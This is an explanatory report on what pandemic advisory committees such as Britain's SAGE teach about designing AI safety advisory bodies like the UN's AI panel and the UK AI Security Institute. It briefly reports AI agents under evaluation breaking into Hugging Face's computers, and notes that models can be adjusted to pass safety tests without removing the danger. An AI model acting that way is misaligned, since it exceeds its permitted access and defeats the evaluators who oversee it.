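# What pandemic advisory committees teach about designing AI safety advisory bodies

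## Pandemic and AI advisory bodies: what they are and how they work

An advisory body is a group of experts that advises a government or an international organisation but does not decide policy. Such groups became unusually prominent during the Covid-19 pandemic, when ministers had to decide within days whether to close schools and borders and turned to scientists for help. Since 2023 governments have set up comparable bodies for artificial intelligence, to learn what advanced AI systems can do, what harm they may cause and which precautions work. The designers of these newer bodies have to decide whom to appoint, what to ask them and how much to publish. The pandemic committees faced the same decisions, and public inquiries and researchers have since examined the results in detail. The comparison is limited, partly because a virus, unlike an AI system, has no developer, but few recent cases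 offer as much evidence on expert advice under pressure.

### Advisers, regulators and task forces

An advisory body can tell a minister that a product looks dangerous, but it relies on the minister or a regulator to act. It lacks a regulator's legal powers to demand documents from a company, refuse a licence or impose a fine. A company must comply with a regulator's decisions or go to court.

An advisory body also differs from a decision-making task force, in which ministers or senior officials run a response, decide who does what and answer for the result. Advisers analyse the problem but have no vote on the decision, so ministers can ignore their analysis.

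Real institutions often mix these roles. During the pandemic, Northern Ireland's Chief Medical Officer, Sir Michael McBride, gave ministers medical advice and was also responsible for public health policy in the Department of Health. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, that he could seem to be "trying to wear two hats". In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the Inquiry's report on political decision-making, Hallett (2025) found it hard to see how he could have kept the two roles apart. She recommended an independent advisory post with no managerial duties in the department.

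Three design choices matter most in this report: composition, mandate and openness. Composition is who sits on a body, including their disciplines, employers, countries and backgrounds. A committee of virologists and modellers can say more about how infections will spread than about how school closures affect children. The mandate is the written statement of what a body may examine, for whom, and with what powers. Openness is how much outsiders can see of the body's membership, papers and disagreements, and how soon. These choices affect one another. For instance, a mandate that covers only science gives the organisers a reason to leave out economists, and if the membership list stays secret, outsiders will not notice that they are missing.

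### SAGE, the main pandemic case

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, or SAGE, was the main channel for scientific advice to the British government during the pandemic. It has no permanent membership. The government convenes it for each crisis, and attendance depends on the nature of the crisis. SAGE gives decision-makers across the United Kingdom a single source of scientific and technical advice, but it does not make or carry out policy. Its official role is limited to scientific matters, and Hallett quotes a description of its advice as a "cross-disciplinary consensus view" of the evidence available at the time.

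Sir Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, called a first precautionary meeting on 22 January 2020 and chaired every meeting after it. Because this was a health emergency, Sir Christopher Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, served as co-chair. Both men also advised the Prime Minister as part of their ordinary jobs, so they led the scientific discussion and reported its results to the top of government.

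People attended meetings as either participants or observers. Participants were expert advisers from inside government or scientists from outside it, and they carried out the debate. Observers represented departments and agencies. They could ask questions or clarify points, but otherwise they listened and reported back to their organisations. This kept the debate to a manageable size while keeping the rest of government informed.

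Much of the detailed work took place in sub-groups. SPI-M-O handled epidemic modelling, which uses mathematics to estimate how an outbreak will grow and what might slow it. It was the emergency arm of the health department's existing modelling committee. SPI-B handled behavioural science, including how people respond to rules and warnings. Its predecessor in the 2009 to 2010 swine flu pandemic had also covered communications, but the government considered communications its own operational responsibility and dropped them from the group's title in February 2020. Other sub-groups dealt with the environment, ethnicity and social care.

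NERVTAG, a committee on new respiratory viruses, stayed outside SAGE and took commissions (specific requests for advice) from both SAGE and the health department. A commission can shape the advice a good deal, since experts usually answer a narrow question narrowly.

SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, or about once a week, and more than 350 scientists contributed to its work. Most of the advisers were unpaid. Nobody had designed the group to operate for so long, as earlier emergencies had been short and self-contained. Hallett concluded that the mechanism worked well and needed no fundamental change, although she found weaknesses in how it recruited participants, received commissions and communicated advice. Her verdict covers the quality of the advice and the system that produced it, but not how well ministers used it. People arguing about SAGE often confuse the two.

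The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also relied on SAGE, heavily at first, and then added their own groups. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's First Minister, complained that SAGE's advice did not fit Scottish circumstances closely enough and that her ministers could not question its participants directly. She asked for a Scottish advisory group, which interpreted SAGE's papers and also produced its own advice. The Welsh Technical Advisory Group did similar work and had nine sub-groups by October 2020. Northern Ireland had no such group until 27 April 2020, after the first wave had forced the largest decisions.

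### Germany, Italy, Sweden and the United States

When the pandemic began, Germany had a strong federal public health institute, the Robert Koch Institute, but no counterpart to SAGE. Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of the sixteen states consulted scientists of their own choosing, some states formed councils, and the national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, published its own statements. Germany had no federal expert council until December 2021, when a new government under Olaf Scholz created one with 19 members.

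The head of Italy's civil protection department set up a Technical Scientific Committee in early February 2020 to advise the national government. The regions run most of the health service, and several formed their own expert committees. A regional president and the health minister could therefore work from different advice about the same outbreak.

Sweden relied on a standing expert agency, the Public Health Agency, which had its own staff. Its state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, became the public face of the response. Swedish law gives agencies considerable independence from ministers in their day-to-day decisions. The agency analysed the outbreak, advised the government and issued recommendations to the public, so it was much more than an advisory body.

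The United States centred its pandemic response on a task force that the White House formed in January 2020. The health secretary, Alex Azar, led it until Vice President Mike Pence took over in late February. Some members, including Anthony Fauci, were distinguished scientists, but they served on it as heads of government agencies. Officials weighed the science and coordinated the response in the same meetings, so an outsider would have had trouble distinguishing the advice from the policy.

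### The AI bodies in late 2026

The AI bodies described here are standing offices, panels with fixed terms, and a report published in regular editions. None is a body that a government convenes for an emergency, like Britain's SAGE.

#### The UN Panel

The broadest of them is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN Panel. The UN General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 in the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Secretary-General recommends forty people after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. Members serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot join.

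António Guterres said in his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN organisations, which he named, had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the Panel. The United States objected, and the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, quoted an American representative who refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" and called the selection "nontransparent". The members' terms began on 12 February 2026, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington, and the Panel first met on 3 March.

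The Assembly asked the Panel for an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, with shorter thematic briefs whenever the Panel thinks them necessary. The Panel's remit excludes military uses. It presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested parties, and its co-chairs may also update the Assembly up to twice a year. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

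The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, only four months after its first meeting. The report's seven domains include the science of AI, the economy, security, human rights, child safety and governance, a far wider field than SAGE ever had to cover. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

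The first thematic brief followed on 21 September 2026. It dealt with an incident that summer in which OpenAI was evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and the agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also stated that a UN secretariat supports its members but does not direct their scientific work, and that the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings.

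That independence sets the Panel apart from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the body people most often compare it with. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, contrasts the two in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments help choose the climate panel's questions and approve its summaries for policymakers, and a full cycle takes six to seven years. The UN Panel publishes every year and doesn't need any government's consent, though outside reviewers have less time to check its drafts. Oweke also notes that the resolution left the Panel's working rules largely unspecified and that four of the forty members work mainly for large American technology companies. The General Assembly can reconsider the Panel's terms of reference in the session that opens in September 2027.

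#### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, is older and narrower. It began when governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The second and latest edition came out in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

More than 30 people wrote the report, with full discretion over its content, and over 100 experts contributed. An Expert Advisory Panel commented on the drafts. Its members were nominated by the European Union, the OECD, the United Nations and 29 countries, including China and India but not the United States. Government backing is quite limited here, because the nominees gave only technical feedback and the report does not necessarily represent the view of any government that supported it. It contains no specific policy recommendations.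 The UK's AI institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, share the secretariat.

The 2026 edition concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. It omits several subjects that the 2025 edition covered, including bias, privacy and copyright, partly to complement the UN Panel's wider assessment. It keeps chapters on jobs and human autonomy.

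Yearly editions go out of date quickly in this field. According to the February text, AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. By December, the best models were often finishing work that takes a skilled person a day or more. The team also publishes updates between editions. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), for example, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

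#### The British and American AI institutes

An AI institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was founded in November 2023 and is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government. Its previous department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, ceased to exist in 2026. According to an AISI recruitment notice, a director and a chief research officer jointly lead a staff of about 200.

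AISI has close ties to ministers. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister in a letter dated 29 November, which his office published the next day (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The Cabinet Office gave Jade Leung, AISI's Vice-Chair, a second post as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

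AISI is not a regulator, however. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in AI models before release, but points out that it cannot legally compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri were writing in mid-November, five weeks after the government announced a package of security measures that included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

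AISI fits the definition of an advisory body only loosely. SAGE brought outside scientists together to interpret evidence that others had mostly gathered. AISI employs its own researchers and produces evidence by testing models. In that respect it looks more like Sweden's Public Health Agency, but unlike that agency, AISI needs developers to grant it access to what it studies.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a research and standards agency in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. It tests models, works with companies on voluntary standards and serves as a point of contact between AI developers and the federal government. Like AISI, it is an office with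 employees rather than a committee with members, so its makeup depends on whom the government hires.

#### The EU scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, and the European Commission adopted the detailed rules for it in March 2025. The Commission selects up to 60 members for renewable two-year terms. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, and can also assist national authorities. Under certain conditions, the panel may send the AI Office a formal alert about a model it suspects of posing a serious risk across the Union. The panel cannot impose fines, but the Commission can, so the panel is closer to legal enforcement than the UN Panel is.

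The table sets the AI bodies beside SAGE.

| Body | Who appoints it | Size | Whom it advises | How often it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Its chairs assemble the experts for each emergency | More than 350 scientists over the Covid-19 response | UK ministers and the devolved governments | As the emergency requires; 105 meetings during Covid-19 |
| UN Panel | UN General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation | 40 members | UN member states, mainly through the Global Dialogue | Once a year, plus thematic briefs |
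| International AI Safety Report | The chair leads the writers; governments and international organisations nominate the advisory panel | More than 30 writers and 32 nominating governments and organisations | Policymakers in general | January 2025 and February 2026, with updates in between |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government, as employer | About 200 staff | UK ministers and other governments | No fixed cycle |
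| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US Commerce Department, as employer | Government office without a fixed membership | US federal government | No fixed cycle |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Up to 60 members | The AI Office and national authorities | On request, plus alerts |

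## How strong the pandemic evidence is and how far it applies to AI

Most research on pandemic advisory bodies consists of case studies, which reconstruct who sat on a committee, what it told ministers and what the ministers did next. These studies can show how a vague mandate or a secret membership list caused problems, but they can't easily show that a different committee would have saved lives, because researchers can't observe the same outbreak under a different committee.

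### What researchers have studied

In *The forest or the trees*, Bouchat, Blum and colleagues summarise their scoping review, a survey of what researchers have written on a subject. They screened 981 academic publications on European advisory bodies from 2020 to 2023 and kept 59. Most of the 59 were qualitative, and they concentrated on the UK, Sweden and the first half of 2020. The literature therefore covers Britain in spring 2020 much better than it covers how most other countries handled later waves.

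Researchers wrote mainly about who sat on pandemic advisory committees, how the committees worked and how governments organised them. They paid little attention to the committees' independence from government, which is one of the first things a designer has to settle.

Medical scientists and practitioners filled the early committees, and governments neglected social scientists for at least the first year. That pattern is well documented, but its effects are much harder to establish. If nearly every country began with a medical committee, researchers have hardly any committees with broader expertise from the same months for comparison.

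Patel (2026) found even less evidence in a more recent review, *Science Advice in Challenging Settings*. Patel screened 1,569 records on science advice under political pressure in Europe, kept 17, and called the field "emerging and fragmented".

Some of the evidence comes from the advisers themselves. *The use of Scientific Advisory Councils in the COVID-19 response* (2023) sets out principles that Western European science advisers agreed at a meeting in Paris in June 2022. *Following the science* is an interview study of scientists on government boards in five European countries, and *There Is No One Truth* (Braun, Sell and colleagues, 2026) combines government documents with interviews of German committee members. The advisers know what happened in their meetings, but they are also judging their own work. A public inquiry can take evidence from both advisers and ministers, but it usually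 covers one country, and its chair already knows how the decisions turned out.

### Comparisons between countries

*From evidence to advice in France, Germany, and the UK* (Jarman, Falkenbach and colleagues, 2024) used process tracing, which retells events in detail to work out which institutions and decisions led to which outcomes. It found that the heads of government in France and the UK preferred advice tailored to their needs and sidelined their existing public health agencies. France set up new councils and took its main decisions in a defence council with confidential proceedings. Germany relied more on the Robert Koch Institute, which published its advice from the start.

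Jarman and colleagues conclude that open and independent advice "appeared to contribute more to good policymaking", partly because voters could see what advisers had told ministers. They say only that Germany's arm's-length system "probably" helped. They found the evidence on which scientists took part unclear, and the three countries too similar to support much of a conclusion.

*The Role of Scientific Expertise in COVID-19 Policy-making* (Hodges, Caperchione and colleagues, 2022) examines official documents and media reports from Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the UK. In all four countries, politicians relied on scientists to justify the first restrictions, then moved away from them as economic and social concerns became more important. Hodges and colleagues decline to say which country had the better approach.

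The two studies disagree about how autonomous Germany's advisers are. Hodges and colleagues rate the main German advisers as less autonomous than the British ones, and point out that the Robert Koch Institute depends on the federal government for money, staff and strategic orders. Jarman and colleagues rate the German advisers as more autonomous, because the law defines the institute's tasks and it reports in public. Both descriptions of the institute can be true. The claim that the pandemic proves advisers should be "independent" is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether that means control of their budget, their questions or their publications.

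The closest comparison is between England and the Canadian province of Ontario, which have similar constitutions (Tuohy, Bevan and Brown, 2023, *Institutional boundaries and the challenges of aligning science advice and policy dynamics*). England had SAGE, which was meeting by January 2020 and worked within the machinery of the Cabinet. Ontario had no counterpart, and its government improvised a complicated set of committees, which by August had 25 sub-groups and more than 500 participants.

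Meanwhile, academics at the University of Toronto brought the province's modellers together in March. An overarching Ontario Science Advisory Table joined them in June. The university's public health school ran the Table, whose terms of reference required it to publish its evidence quickly. In April 2021 the Table publicly criticised government policy, and the government soon reversed parts of it.

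Tuohy and colleagues see advantages in both arrangements. SAGE was ready months before the Ontario Table, but they argue that its closed membership encouraged groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to stop testing its shared assumptions. The Table could speak freely but never won a permanent mandate. Yet in March 2020 Ontario acted somewhat sooner than England, even though the Table did not yet exist. They suggest that the lack of clear advice alarmed Ontario's government into acting. They call the link between structures and outcomes an association at best. Brown, who assesses the Table favourably, works at the school that ran it and so is not a complete outsider.

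The widest project is EScAPE, in which more than a hundred researchers are evaluating pandemic advice in almost 20 countries. Pielke, who is a participant, summarises its first reports in *Improve how science advice is provided to governments*. Formal advisory systems performed unevenly, and there was no agreement on what "science advice" meant. Some governments treated it as public health guidance, while others gathered a wider range of experts.

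Pielke also describes the rise of "shadow" groups, such as Britain's Independent SAGE, in which experts organised themselves to challenge official advice. A group in the Philippines improved decisions, but Pielke warns that others promoted fringe views or damaged trust. EScAPE's breadth makes it good for finding recurring problems but less useful for ranking advisory systems that had different jobs.

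### Why death rates do not rank committees

These qualifications still matter when looking at death totals. Hodges and colleagues give the following totals up to 20 February 2022 or the nearest available date.

| Country | Main advisory body | Covid-19 deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Outbreak Management Team, about forty medical specialists | 1,256 |
| Germany | Robert Koch Institute, a federal agency | 1,445 |
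| UK | SAGE and its sub-groups | 2,356 |
| Italy | Technical Scientific Committee, twelve scientific experts | 2,534 |

Factors other than committee membership may explain why the table appears to favour a purely medical committee. The virus reached Italy and the UK early, while Germany had more time to prepare and less strain on its hospitals. The countries also used different definitions and testing regimes. In early March 2020 the Dutch and British governments both hesitated to impose severe measures, yet their death rates were far apart two years later. Both hesitated because they believed in herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that a disease struggles to spread.

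Even places under the same national committee fared differently. In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) estimated that the outbreak in London and the South East began about two weeks before the rest of England's. London's epidemic was therefore further along when the national lockdown began. The researchers estimated that London had 96 first-wave deaths per 100,000 people, against 86 for England as a whole, although Londoners are younger on average.

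The death rates in the Canadian comparison also don't match the committees being compared. Tuohy and colleagues collected four estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the normal number), in which the British rate was between 2.4 and 3.3 times the Canadian one. These rates are national, but the committees they compare on lockdowns served England and one Canadian province. Much of the first wave was also over before the Ontario Table began work.

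State capacity matters too. England and Ontario both had too few tests in early 2020, so advisers in both places had to guess how far the virus had spread. A single grade for the British system would also hide how much its performance varied. The government locked down late but bought vaccines very quickly, and Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, was central to both efforts. By March 2021 the government's Vaccine Taskforce had secured access to 457 million doses of eight vaccines.

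### What a week's delay cost

The most quoted figure from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concerns the timing of the first lockdown, which began on 23 March 2020. In her statement on the publication of *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett said the evidence suggested that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England in the first wave, up to 1 July, by 48%, or about 23,000.

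The figure comes from Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, and from a paper he co-wrote with Knock and colleagues. Their model divides England by region and age, treats care homes separately, and follows people from infection through hospital to recovery or death. The researchers fitted it to recorded deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys, then reran it with the lockdown date changed.

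In the model, locking down a week earlier lowered estimated first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% probability that the lower figure was between 15,900 and 38,400 (the 95% credible interval). Locking down a week later raised deaths to 132,800. Timing mattered this much because infections were growing exponentially. Tuohy and colleagues quote Ferguson as saying that the epidemic was doubling every three to four days. At that rate, it grew three- to fivefold in a week.

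The Inquiry's executive summary was too confident about the modelling. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, objected to the claim that modelling had "established" the reduction in deaths and found that the summary could mislead readers about what the model had changed. The government announced voluntary measures on 16 March 2020 and the mandatory lockdown a week later. The summary attributed the 23,000 fewer deaths to an earlier lockdown alone, but Ferguson confirmed that the model had introduced both steps a week earlier. In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive, but maintained that the wider evidence supported an earlier lockdown.

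*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used a second model and also estimated that acting a week earlier would have saved lives, in this case 34,000 by 1 June. Both estimates count deaths only up to the summer of 2020. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions had also come sooner. The BBC, in *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, noted that the Inquiry does not suggest the death toll for the whole pandemic would have been lower.

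The estimate also leaves out the harm restrictions did. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) argue that British statistics tended to overstate the risk from the virus and understate the risks of the response.

The figure roughly estimates the harm from delay in the first wave, but it can't show what caused the delay. According to Tuohy and colleagues, SAGE's scientists wanted more certainty and held back from recommending a lockdown until shortly before it happened. Jarman and colleagues stress that the government had modelling projections by 13 March and still did not act. Hallett blames all four UK governments for "a lost month" in February and points to the inadequate testing and tracing system.

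Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If the advisers hesitated, a more varied or more open committee might have acted sooner. If ministers delayed acting on a warning, new committee members would have changed little. If nobody knew how far the virus had spread, the money should have gone to testing. The model can't show which explanation is right because it includes the lockdown date but doesn't represent the committee.

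### Advice, use and results

People arguing about March 2020 mix up three outcomes. The first is the quality of the advice, which depends on whether it fitted the evidence available at the time and acknowledged the gaps. The second is whether decision-makers considered the advice and acted on it. The third is what then happened to people's health, schooling and income under the policy.

On 21 September 2020, SAGE advised a two-week "circuit-breaker" lockdown in England, and the government declined. A longer national lockdown followed on 5 November. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have shortened the November lockdown or perhaps avoided it. On that reading, the advice was sound but the result was poor because ministers did not follow it.

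It is easy to count how often governments use a committee's advice, but the count is easy to misread. Jarman and colleagues cite a study by members of France's High Council for Public Health, which found that policymakers used 73% of the council's recommendations (Bruat and colleagues, 2022, *Interaction between science advice and policymaking in time of COVID-19*). But the council dealt mostly with operational matters such as treatment and hygiene, and governments can accept advice on hygiene more easily than advice to close the country. President Macron rejected his scientific advisers' case for a third lockdown in January 2021. Bouchat and colleagues also report that policymakers in the UK, Denmark, France and Germany used advice selectively, picking what justified their decisions.

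A committee's design affects the quality of its advice, the use of that advice and the eventual results to different degrees. The choice of members most directly affects quality, and the mandate and access to ministers affect use. Results depend on both quality and use, and on much that no committee controls. A finding that economists noticed costs that epidemiologists had missed is therefore easier to trust than a claim that adding economists saved lives.

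### What carries over to AI

None of these country comparisons considers AI. Patel initially included AI as a search term but dropped it because most of the results were about science advice on AI policy rather than AI's effect on advisory systems. The two literatures seem to have developed separately, so designers of AI safety advisory bodies have to judge which parts of the pandemic experience apply.

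The need to advise before the evidence is complete applies well to AI. Tuohy and colleagues use Sheila Jasanoff's term "serviceable truths" for knowledge that meets scientific standards and is good enough to support a decision. They think SAGE's search for certainty slowed its advice in March 2020. AI advisers face the same temptation to seek certainty before advising when a new system shows a dangerous ability in a few tests and the government wants to know within days how serious it is.

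AI questions, like pandemic questions, cross disciplines. Closing schools involved epidemiology, education and family income, while restricting a model that finds security flaws involves computer security, law and competition. Both decisions also require a judgement about whose interests come first. Pandemic committees neglected social scientists early on, and AI bodies could make the same mistake.

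Scientists can expect pressure in both fields. Hallett said that some experts suffered appalling abuse and threats, and that the slogan "following the science" gave the false impression that decisions rested solely on SAGE's advice. Hodges and colleagues found that Dutch ministers pressed the chair of the Outbreak Management Team over measures such as reopening primary schools. AI advisers may face the same pressure from politicians. They may also depend on AI companies for jobs, research money or access, and the pandemic studies offer much less guidance on that.

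### Where AI differs

AI companies hold much of the knowledge and data that their advisers need. In the pandemic, governments held a great deal of it, and Tuohy and colleagues note that access to government data was one reason scientists volunteered. Ontario's health ministry built a portal for the modellers. An AI company can refuse to share, which weakens the Ontario lesson that a university group can be both independent and well informed. The lesson about data becomes more important, because English advisers struggled for some months without enough tests, but an AI panel with no right of access could lack the data it needs indefinitely.

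The vaccine task forces may be a closer precedent for AI than SAGE is, because firms held the crucial knowledge. Four of the British task force's 11 members, including its chair, came from the biotechnology industry. However, the British government was also a large customer, which gave companies a good reason to cooperate.

AI has no agreed measure of harm like infections or deaths. Even Covid-19 deaths were hard to count, and estimates of British excess deaths in roughly the first year range from 100 to 171 per 100,000 people. Still, everyone accepted that deaths mattered, and the data soon showed whether infections were falling. AI test scores measure performance on a test, and incident counts include only the incidents that somebody notices and reports. If a feared attack never happens, it may be because the precautions worked or because the danger was small.

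For this reason, pandemic modelling groups are a weaker guide. They could combine several teams' results because the teams were estimating the same quantities. The case for publishing the evidence and reasoning behind advice is stronger, because outsiders will have few results to check the advice against.

Experts also disagree more deeply about AI than they did about the pandemic. Pandemic scientists argued about masks, schools and the timing of lockdowns, but they broadly shared a theory of how epidemics grow. AI researchers disagree about whether losing control of advanced systems is a realistic danger, and about what would count as evidence for it. SAGE's practice of producing one consensus view would therefore suit AI poorly, because an agreed text might be too vague to help or might hide the disagreement. The lessons about including rival schools of thought matter more, and a panel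 that leaves out a large camp is also likely to face a shadow panel.

AI development has no first case and no obvious date for standing advisers down, so SAGE's practice of convening a new group for each emergency is a less useful model. Permanent staff and established working relationships matter more for AI, but none of the purpose-built bodies that Tuohy and colleagues studied obtained a permanent mandate. Pielke thinks advisory systems generally work well on subjects such as climate change and vaccine approval, and bodies of that kind may be better models for a yearly AI assessment. The pandemic experience applies more directly to a single incident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

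A standing body also has to survive changes of government. Patel's review found that advisers in politicised settings rely less on their formal mandate and more on personal trust, and can lose influence quickly if they lose that trust, even if their work is good.

Finally, the makers of an AI system can add a safeguard, limit who may use the system or withdraw it, so advice can address the danger at its source. This strengthens the case for acting early. Hallett thought that introducing milder restrictions sooner might have shortened the mandatory lockdown or even made it unnecessary, and an AI developer can take precautions before anyone outside the company uses the product. Research on public compliance, the work of SPI-B, is less central for AI advisers, who need to understand how a handful of companies respond to rivals, customers and regulators.

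The same flexibility makes the advice go out of date sooner. A developer can replace a model a week after advisers test it, or adjust it to pass their test without removing the underlying danger. Advisers therefore need to repeat their tests when the model changes.

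## Setting the mandate and the link to decision-makers

A government that sets up an advisory body should put in writing what the body may examine, who may ask it questions, who receives the answers, and who decides what to do. Several British bodies entered the pandemic without such written terms. Ian Young, chief scientific adviser to Northern Ireland's health department, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that nobody wrote down his pandemic remit at the outset. The head of Public Health Wales said the agency's advice "was about everything". The inquiry found that the agency's role became clearer only after a response plan of 4 May 2020, and that it has no full record of its advice from the early months.

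For a while, it was also unclear who was receiving SAGE's advice. SAGE normally reported to COBR, the British government's emergency committee. In mid-March 2020 the government set up new ministerial groups, and Patrick Vallance said it was "less clear how science advice was feeding into" them, although the Prime Minister's office still heard the advice directly. In May the government replaced those groups with two cabinet committees and a Covid-19 Taskforce in the Cabinet Office. Hallett wants SAGE to have one constant reporting line from the first day of any future emergency.

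### How commissions failed

Officials often asked badly scoped questions. Vallance said that many were too detailed for the available evidence, and that requests to model very specific scenarios overwhelmed SPI-M-O, the modelling group. Peter Horby, who chaired the committee on new respiratory viruses, found some commissions from Public Health England too broad. James Rubin, the first chair of the behavioural group SPI-B, described some early requests as unclear or vague. Advisers had to ask what the question meant, which delayed the answer.

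In the first months, most commissions came from the secretariat that served COBR, but departments also bypassed it and went straight to SAGE's sub-groups. Catherine Noakes, who chaired the environmental modelling group, recalled direct commissions from the Cabinet Office with "almost impossible timescales". Christopher Whitty thought, and Hallett agreed, that an early "central clearinghouse", in which senior scientists and policymakers sorted the requests, would have helped the groups set priorities.

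In Northern Ireland, all scientific advice reached the governing Executive through the health department, so ministers as a group could not commission work from the Strategic Intelligence Group, the local counterpart to SAGE.

The British government changed its process in the summer of 2020, when the Government Office for Science, which supports the chief scientist, began working with the new Taskforce to triage and track requests. Triage means checking and clarifying each request, ranking it against the others, and rejecting it if it falls outside the group's remit. Tracking means logging who asked for what and what answer they received, so that two departments do not order the same work. From December 2020 the head of the Taskforce also attended SAGE and SPI-M-O meetings, which gave the scientists a better idea of which policies the government might consider. Wales introduced a formal process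 only in March 2021, a year after the first lockdown.

Hallett concluded that commissioning improved. She relies on testimony from people who sent or received the requests, and cites no figures on how quickly groups answered before and after the change. Still, the advisers who complained came from different groups and had no obvious reason to invent the same problem, and a log of requests takes little work to keep.

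### Options that nobody asked about

The most serious failure was that the modelling group SPI-M-O was "slow to model the implication of lockdown policies", as John Edmunds, one of its members, told the Inquiry. He was unsure whether such radical measures were politically acceptable, so the group spent less time on them in early March 2020 than he later thought it should have. Ballo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) say more generally that scientific advisers frame their models and advice around what they think is politically possible.

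Epidemiologists were therefore guessing about politics, and ministers had less analysis of a lockdown, the option they soon chose. Hallett blames the government's failure to state its objectives and "red lines", and recommends that governments explain their strategy to advisers. That would have helped in March 2020 if ministers had said they were open to a lockdown. But if they had called one unthinkable, the modellers would have had even less reason to study it. A mandate should therefore also include analysing serious options outside current policy.

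Advisers can do some of this on their own initiative. Andrew Morris, who chaired the Scottish Government's Covid-19 advisory group, estimated that the government had commissioned about 80% of its advice. The group gave uncommissioned advice eight times, on topics from testing to risk communication. Morris considered this a strength of an independent group, because it could "do more than just answer the questions that were posed".

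Permission to volunteer advice is not enough, however. Much of SPI-M-O's research was also uncommissioned, yet the group still neglected lockdowns. Members with little time will tend to work on what they believe the government wants. An annual or monthly slot for options nobody has requested would give them a reason to consider those as well.

### "Following the science"

British ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett objects that the phrase hid the other considerations behind decisions, such as the economy, and suggested that scientists held one settled view.

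The phrase "following the science" misled people more about who was responsible for early policy than about what the policy was. *The UK Government's COVID-19 Policy*, a study from the University of Stirling, found that initial policy was highly consistent with advice from the government's own scientists. In practice "the science" meant "our scientists", and ministers ignored or excluded many other sources. But choosing whom to listen to and accepting a policy's downsides were still political decisions. Vallance later said that the phrase "elided the advice with the policy". Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, thought ministers had used it as a "shield".

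Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, disagreed that the approach gave scientists too much responsibility, arguing that they gave advice and politicians then decided. He described the formal procedure correctly, but people watching a press conference could not see it, because all they saw was scientists standing beside ministers and nobody representing the other evidence.

*Following the science*, by Colman and colleagues, draws on interviews with 21 advisers in Belgium, the Netherlands, the UK, Sweden and Germany between December 2020 and April 2021. A Dutch adviser resented hearing the Prime Minister say that he did what the advisory board said, because it implied that the board was responsible for a political choice. Some advisers said politicians had asked them not to comment on policy. Most thought the government should decide, but they disagreed about whether to speak out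 when it ignored them. In *Reflections on UK science–policy relationships in the light of Covid-19*, Michie (2024) asks whether scientists have a social responsibility to challenge politicians who contradict the evidence. A mandate can at least settle whether members may do so as individuals.

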